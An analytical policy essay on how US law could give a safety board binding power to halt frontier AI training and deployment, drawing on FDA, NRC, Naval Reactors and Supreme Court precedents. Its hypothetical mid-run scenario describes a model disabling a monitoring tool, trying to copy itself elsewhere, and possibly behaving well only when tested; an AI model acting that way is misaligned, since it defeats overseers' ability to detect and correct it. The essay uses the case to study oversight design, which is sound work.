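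Hashim acknowledged some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including stronger security requirements and provisions on containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Congress could let a Commerce order take effect immediately but expire after, say, ten days unless a court extended it. Officials could then act on incomplete evidence without waiting for a judge, and a company in Anthropic's position would still get a ruling.

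### Should a model need approval?

The bills differ most clearly on whether a developer should have to wait for permission. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this question in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as minimum requirements for experiments combined with a license that depends at least partly on the results, and concluded that a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI poorly.

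One of their reasons is that the product is hard to define. A drug company sells the same pill it tested, but a developer can update a model after approval, and customers can connect it to new tools. The potential harms are also deeply uncertain, so it is unclear what the tests should look for. Many companies may be involved in building, adapting and using a model, and it may also harm people who did not choose to use it.

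They did not rule out licensing in the future, and expected better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of these difficulties. Weak tests are also a problem for a regulator that can only halt models. Under licensing, at least, the developer bears the consequences of not knowing whether a model is safe, and the developer is in the best position to pay for better tests.

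A regulator with the power to block AI models may still approve almost all of them if it can't judge the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a policy blueprint with a federal gate before release, warned that such a gate binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose five developers each submitted six models a year. If each review took 30 days, CAISI would have only two or three under way at any time, but even if it spent its entire $10 million budget on reviews, it would have only about $330,000 for each. The private evaluators in the MONITOR Act would relieve CAISI of some of this work, but someone in government would still have to be able to tell when their findings shouldn't be trusted.

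The most familiar objection is that waiting for approval delays a model's benefits to people such as doctors and programmers. Defenders of computer systems may also need the model before attackers get something similar. A license requirement delays every covered developer in the same way, so a careful company wouldn't lose customers to a domestic rival that skipped the tests, though it could still lose them to a foreign one. A short review deadline, like the FDA's 30-day wait for drug trials, could be a compromise, but it can lead reviewers to object simply because they have run out of time.

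Requiring approval could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers, tests and months without sales. The usual reply is to regulate only the biggest developers, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors expected its strictest duties to affect only a handful. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier developers in June, and suggested that with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. This reply is convincing as long as dangerous models are expensive to build. If small companies learn to build them cheaply, the law will have to cover those companies too or leave some dangerous models unregulated.

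The remaining objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Evaluators whom developers choose and pay are at risk, and so are officials who hope to work for an AI company later. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their selection or pay, but they would be more exposed to pressure from the White House. Published standards and written reasons would help against both kinds of pressure, because outsiders could see when a regulator had treated companies differently. They would not protect an official who refused to approve a model the president wanted released. Under each of the three Commerce bills, the final decision would rest with a department whose head the president can dismiss at any time.

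## What law a government AI project's safety board would need

The pending bills would let a federal official block a private company's model. If the government trained the model itself, both the people trying to finish the training run and the people trying to stop it would probably work for the President.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Its detailed suggestions covered multiyear contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies, but not a safety board.

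### One agency against another

In 1986, radioactive material spilled from a barrel at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The NRC later proposed to fine the Air Force $102,500 for failing to report the spill properly. The Air Force objected that one part of the executive branch could not fine another until the President had settled the dispute, and that the NRC could not sue to collect the money.

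In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1989), the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the NRC could fine the Air Force because the President had not stepped in. The President must have a chance to review a dispute between subordinates but doesn't have to take it. The lawyers were much more doubtful about a lawsuit over the fine, because courts decide disputes between opposing parties and two executive agencies are usually the same party. The Attorney General would decide whether the Air Force owed the money, and the President could settle any remaining disagreement. The office's *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997) similarly found that the EPA could fine other agencies under the Clean Air Act.

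One executive body can therefore bind another as long as the President allows it. An AI safety board with a veto could stop a department head, but to stop a President it would have to withhold something the President can't supply alone, such as money or a permission that Congress requires by law.

Fines would add little, since a federal project would pay them with public money. The U.S. Code's *Restriction on use of funds to pay penalties under environmental laws* generally bars the Energy Department from using its naval reactor or nuclear weapons budgets to pay environmental fines for its defense sites.

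### Government reactors without an NRC license

The Atomic Energy Act exempts most of the Energy Department's reactors from NRC licensing, along with reactors that the military acquires for its own use on the President's authority. The department regulates its own reactors and weapons plants. The U.S. Code's *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities* (2025) also forbids the use of federal funds for NRC licensing of the department's defense facilities.

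Congress made exceptions when it split up the AEC in 1974, letting the NRC license a short list of government facilities. The list is now in the U.S. Code section *Licensing and related regulatory functions respecting selected Administration facilities*. It includes some storage facilities for highly radioactive waste, and reactors that supply a utility's customers or demonstrate a design for commercial use. In 1998 Congress added a plant that would turn plutonium into fuel for commercial reactors, and according to the U.S. Code, it had to lift the spending ban for that plant. The NRC approved construction in 2005, but the government cancelled the unfinished plant in 2018 because of its cost. The law can therefore allow outside licensing of a government project, but this plant never got far enough to show what would happen if the NRC refused permission to operate.

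The wording of such exceptions matters. In 2025 the Energy Department began a program in which private companies build test reactors under its authority, an arrangement TechSpot described as sidestepping the NRC. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Pathway to Test Advanced Reactors* describes the program as research and development that does not "demonstrate reactors for commercial suitability". That phrase closely follows the boundary in the 1974 law. Two of the reactors had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction by 2 July 2026, according to *Reactor Pilot Program Hits Important Milestone* (2026) on UA Get Involved, a union's website.

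A government AI project could classify every training run as research. A law creating a safety board should therefore define which runs the board oversees by something an inspector can measure, such as the amount of computation used, and let the board lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

Naval Reactors, which builds and maintains the reactors in US submarines and aircraft carriers, is the strongest example in favor of self-regulation. One director runs it within both the Navy and the Energy Department, and is responsible for the reactors' safety as well as their performance. Congress rejected combining those responsibilities for civilian reactors in 1974. But the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counted 97 reactors in operation and more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience, and reported no adverse effect on human health or the environment. This is the program's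 own assessment, although a serious reactor accident on a warship would be hard to hide.

President Reagan set out the director's powers in a 1982 executive order, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, sets and enforces safety standards, and has direct access to both departments' Secretaries. The term is eight years, unless the two Secretaries agree to end it early. Congress later kept the order in force "until changed by law", so a new President can't revoke it alone.

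An AI project could copy the director's long term and technical qualification, but it would lack the naval program's other advantages. Naval engineers have refined similar reactors for seven decades, and crews live close enough to the reactors to be harmed if one fails. An AI project would be trying to build something new as quickly as possible, so its director would have to choose between speed and safety much more often.

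### Four ways to write the veto

Congress or the President could give a board its veto in four legal forms, which differ most in who can take it away.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | How a President might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A presidential charter | The President, at any time | Revoke or amend it |
| A law that requires the board's certificate before training or deployment | Congress | Replace the board's members, or interpret the law narrowly |
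| A spending ban that only the board's certificate lifts | Congress; a ban in an annual spending act also lapses unless Congress renews it | Use money that the ban doesn't cover |
| A license from an outside regulator | Congress | Replace the regulator's leaders, or claim an exemption |

A charter signed by the President is the quickest option to create, and it would let the board stop a department head unless the department head persuaded the President to intervene. It would not protect the board from that President or the next one unless Congress wrote it into law, as it did for Naval Reactors.

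A certificate law would make it unlawful for an agency or its contractors to start a covered run, continue it past a set point, or deploy the model without the board's written certificate of approval. If the President dismissed the whole board, the project would still lack the certificate it needed to proceed.

A spending ban works through the officials who approve payments, who can face discipline, and in serious cases prosecution, for knowingly spending money that Congress has not made available. But a President can defy a ban. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the funding required. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, but nobody faced prosecution. The administration argued that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life, and a President who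 feared losing an AI race would probably argue that waiting would endanger the country.

The ban would also not cover a company that trained a model at its own expense and then gave the government access to it. A certificate law would cover that company if the law applied to everyone working for the project, so using both forms would be stronger than using either alone.

An outside regulator that also licensed private developers would, like the FDA, have the advantage of seeing many applicants' evidence, and it wouldn't disappear if the project ended. But the project would have good reasons to ask for an exemption on grounds of secrecy, like the one Congress gave the nuclear weapons plants.

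### A halt order already in federal contracts

A government project that relied on contractors might already have a way to stop their work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause, *Stop-Work Order* (1989), lets the contracting officer, who manages a contract for the government, order the company in writing to stop all or part of its work for up to 90 days. The company must comply immediately. This order comes from the customer and is separate from workers' stop-work authority, despite the similar name.

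The stop-work clause has several gaps as a safety power. The contracting officer who issues the order works for the agency that wants the model. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Suspension of Work, Stop-Work Orders, and Government Delay of Work* also requires the officer to get a more senior official's approval. The government can leave the clause out of a negotiated research contract. When the clause is used, the government must cancel the order or terminate the work within 90 days, unless the company agrees to a longer stop. If the government does neither and the company hasn't agreed to an extension, the company must resume work.

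The government may also have to pay for the delay. At the chip prices in the earlier example, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 90 days would cost $540 million. The company would recover only costs that properly belonged to the contract, and could reduce the bill by using the chips for something else.

Congress could give the board a useful power by making the stop-work clause compulsory for covered runs and requiring the contracting officer to issue the order whenever the board asked for it. It would also have to require the board's consent before work resumed. The clause still would not let the board stop government employees from training a model on government computers.

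### Who can cast a binding vote?

Anyone can give the government advice, but the Constitution limits who can give binding orders on its behalf. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people with "significant authority" under federal law are officers, and that only the President, a court or the head of a department can appoint them. Congressional leaders had chosen some members of the Federal Election Commission, so the commission could not enforce the law.

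A sound decision can be overturned because the official who made it was improperly appointed. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house judges were officers, so their selection by agency staff was invalid. Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser appealing a penalty, won a new hearing before a different judge. A contractor could challenge an AI board's halt order on the same ground, even if the model was dangerous.

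If an AI board's refusal is to be final below the President, the Senate has to confirm the board's members. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges whom the Commerce Secretary had appointed, and whose rulings no superior in the executive branch could review. The Supreme Court held that only an officer nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate could make such final decisions, so it let the Patent Office's director review the rulings. If a Cabinet secretary appoints the AI board's members, a Senate-confirmed official must be able to reverse their decisions. The veto would provide very little protection if that official also runs the project.

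Congress can't keep the veto for itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel the executive branch's decision not to deport someone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only through a bill that passes both houses and goes to the President. A congressional committee therefore can't grant or refuse an AI project's certificate. Congress can require notice and a waiting period, which gives it time to pass a law.

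Until June 2026, Congress could also have protected the board's members from dismissal under *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which let it protect members of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled that decision, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials under the President's "general administrative control" must be removable at will. On the same day, the Court protected members of the Federal Reserve's board because of the central bank's unusual history. An AI board would have no comparable history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the Federal Reserve ruling as narrow.

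The Court left some room for offices without executive power, and gave investigating and informing as examples of functions that might qualify. An advisory board might keep its removal protection because it can't stop work, so Congress may have to choose between protecting a board's members and giving the board a veto. A board with a veto over a government project would probably have executive power, even if it gave no orders to the public. Contractors would have to obey it, and deciding what the government may do with its own project is at least as close to the President's job as enforcing consumer law.

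Congress still has other tools, including quorums, Senate confirmation and supermajority votes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose a board has five members, needs three votes to certify a run, and refuses by 3 to 2. The President then dismisses the three who refused. The other two can't issue a certificate, so the run can't start until the Senate confirms another member. If the law had required only a majority of the members in office, the remaining two could have approved the run immediately. Congress would also have to bar temporary members, or the President might fill the empty seats without the Senate.

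Under this arrangement, the Senate could hold up the project by refusing to confirm anyone. The weapons plants have the opposite problem, because they keep operating when their safety board lacks a quorum.

### Control without dismissal

A President can also influence a board without firing anyone. Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), lets the White House budget office adjust how independent agencies divide their spending and bar spending on particular activities where the law allows it. The order also makes the President's and Attorney General's views on questions of law binding on everyone in the executive branch.

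If the Attorney General decided that "training run" did not include further training of an existing model, the board's staff would have to accept this, and most of the project's work might escape review. Congress could make it harder for work to escape review by defining the law's terms in detail and setting aside a fixed sum for the board's tests.

The board's funding should grow with the project. If the project cost $5 billion a year, 2% of that would give the board $100 million, ten times CAISI's budget. The board's testers would also need a reserved share of the project's chips. Otherwise, the project could keep a model from being tested by refusing the board computing time. One percent of a 100,000-chip system would give the board 1,000 chips.

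Secrecy is a harder problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced the President's control of classified information to the Constitution and declined to let a personnel board review the substance of a security clearance denial. A President could probably exclude a troublesome member of the safety board by withdrawing their clearance. A certificate law would at least discourage this, since the board could not certify a run it was unable to examine. The law could also require the project to send every dangerous test result to the board and the project's director at the same time, and protect employees who reported a failure to do so.

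### Who could go to court?

The board probably could not sue if the project ignored it. Courts have heard some cases that looked like disputes between agencies, but the Office of Legal Counsel explained that one side usually stood in for a private interest. In *United States v. ICC* (1949), for example, the government challenged a ruling by its own transport regulator, but its real opponents were railroads it accused of overcharging.

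This exception would help opponents of a halt order more than people trying to enforce one. A contractor that lost money because of a halt order would have a private interest that let it challenge the board. Few people could show a similar personal injury from a run that continued illegally, especially a secret one. Congress could try to create a right to sue, but courts would still require a real injury.

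A law requiring runs to be certified would have to rely mainly on people refusing to take part in uncertified runs and on technical controls. It could protect an engineer who refused, and a contractor's lawyers would probably advise the company not to take part. A technical lock that only the board could release would be stronger still.

### An override that leaves a record

The President would need a way to overrule the board in an emergency. An override would also make the law easier to defend in court, given the Justice Department's view that a President must be able to review subordinates' decisions.

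Nuclear exports provide a precedent. In May 1980 the NRC unanimously refused to license uranium fuel for India's Tarapur power station, because India did not allow international inspections of all its nuclear facilities. The inspection requirement bound only the NRC, according to the Justice Department's *The President's Authority to Order Export of Special Nuclear Material*. The President could order the export if he determined that withholding it would seriously harm US efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, or would "otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security".

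President Carter did so that June and sent the reasons to Congress. Both houses had to object to stop the shipment. The House voted against it by a wide margin, but the Senate let it go ahead by 48 votes to 46. Carter prevailed, but only after defending the decision in public for three months. *Chadha* later ruled out this kind of congressional vote, so an AI law would need a different way to limit the override. It could provide that an override:

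1. carries the President's own signature, with no power to delegate it;
2. names the run, describes the danger the board found, and explains why waiting would be worse;
3. reaches the board and the relevant congressional committees within 24 hours, with the board's findings attached and a classified section if necessary;
4. covers one run and expires after 30 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it.

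The expiry date matters most because the President has to win a vote in Congress to continue a run past it. Without it, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop a run that the President was determined to continue. Thirty days is long enough to finish many training runs, so Congress might prefer a shorter period.

### A dangerous result halfway through a run

Suppose a government project is six weeks into a twelve-week run on 100,000 chips. At two in the morning, a routine test finds that the latest version of the model has switched off a monitoring tool and tried to copy itself to another computer. The director believes the test is faulty and wants to continue. The table shows what would happen next under two different boards.

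| Time after the result | Advisory board | Board with the full set of powers |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The project's testers tell the director. Training continues. | The testers' system alerts the director and the board's duty officer. The result breaches a condition of the run's certificate. |
| 1 hour | The director orders a second test. | The duty officer issues a halt order. Engineers save a checkpoint and stop the run. |
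| 12 hours | The second test finds nothing, and the director treats the first as a fault. | The board's own testers repeat the test ten times, and the model tries to copy itself in three of them. |
| 30 hours | A worried engineer tells a board member. | The board reviews the evidence and votes 4 to 1 to keep the run stopped. |
| 3 days | The board sends a letter recommending a pause. | The director asks the President for an override. The President reads the board's findings and declines to sign one. |
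| 5 days | The department promises a written reply within 45 days. | The project goes back to an earlier checkpoint and changes the training method, under the board's supervision. |
| 10 days | The run is more than a week further on, and staff have begun to use the model in their work. | The new version passes 200 repeat tests, and the board allows the full run to resume. |

At $250,000 an hour, ten days of idle chips would cost about $60 million, plus the cost of repeating lost work. If the board's testers had instead confirmed that the first test was faulty, the board could have lifted the halt at its meeting after 30 hours, at a cost of about $7 million. Under the earlier stopping rule, a $7 million stop is worthwhile if the chance of a $1 billion loss is above 0.7%.

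The board could still be wrong, because even 200 clean tests would show only that the model probably misbehaved less than about 1.5% of the time in those conditions, and a model that could tell it was being tested might behave well only during the tests. A careful director would have stopped the run without a board, so the legal powers matter when the director is less careful or has promised the President a finished model by a certain date.

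Most of the difference in the first 12 hours comes from information and the duty officer's authority to act alone. Even with a veto, a board that could stop work only after its five members met would have lost 30 hours.

### The national-security objection

The main objection to a veto is that a rival country would not wait. If China were a few weeks behind, a cautious board could make the United States lose its lead in a technology with great military value. The board's members would also be unelected, whereas voters can hold the President responsible for the country's defense. Roberts made a similar argument in *Slaughter*, where he wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame".

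A veto does more harm when the project's lead is small. Three ten-day halts would use up a sixth of a six-month lead, but all of a one-month lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted a government AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024), argued that the United States needs a healthy lead partly to have time to get safety right. A lead is of little use for that purpose if nobody has the authority to stop work. The objection to a veto is much stronger in a very close race, which is the case the override is meant for. Requiring written reasons for an override would also make it easier to know whom to blame.

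The objection also depends on the model being an asset. A model that disables its monitors and copies itself to other computers may be as dangerous to its owner as to an enemy. The military also already accepts strict technical control of equipment it badly needs. Naval Reactors, for example, can insist on its safety standards even though the Navy wants its submarines at sea.

A board with 50 cleared staff would add some security risk, since every additional person with access might leak or become a target for spies. The added risk would be fairly small, because a project on this scale would employ hundreds or thousands of people.

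Some critics would prefer no national project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI could provoke rivals to sabotage it or speed up their own work. A domestic safety board would do little to prevent this, because foreign governments could not check what it did in secret. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its overseers would not all answer to one President, but it would need agreement among countries now competing to build the same technology.
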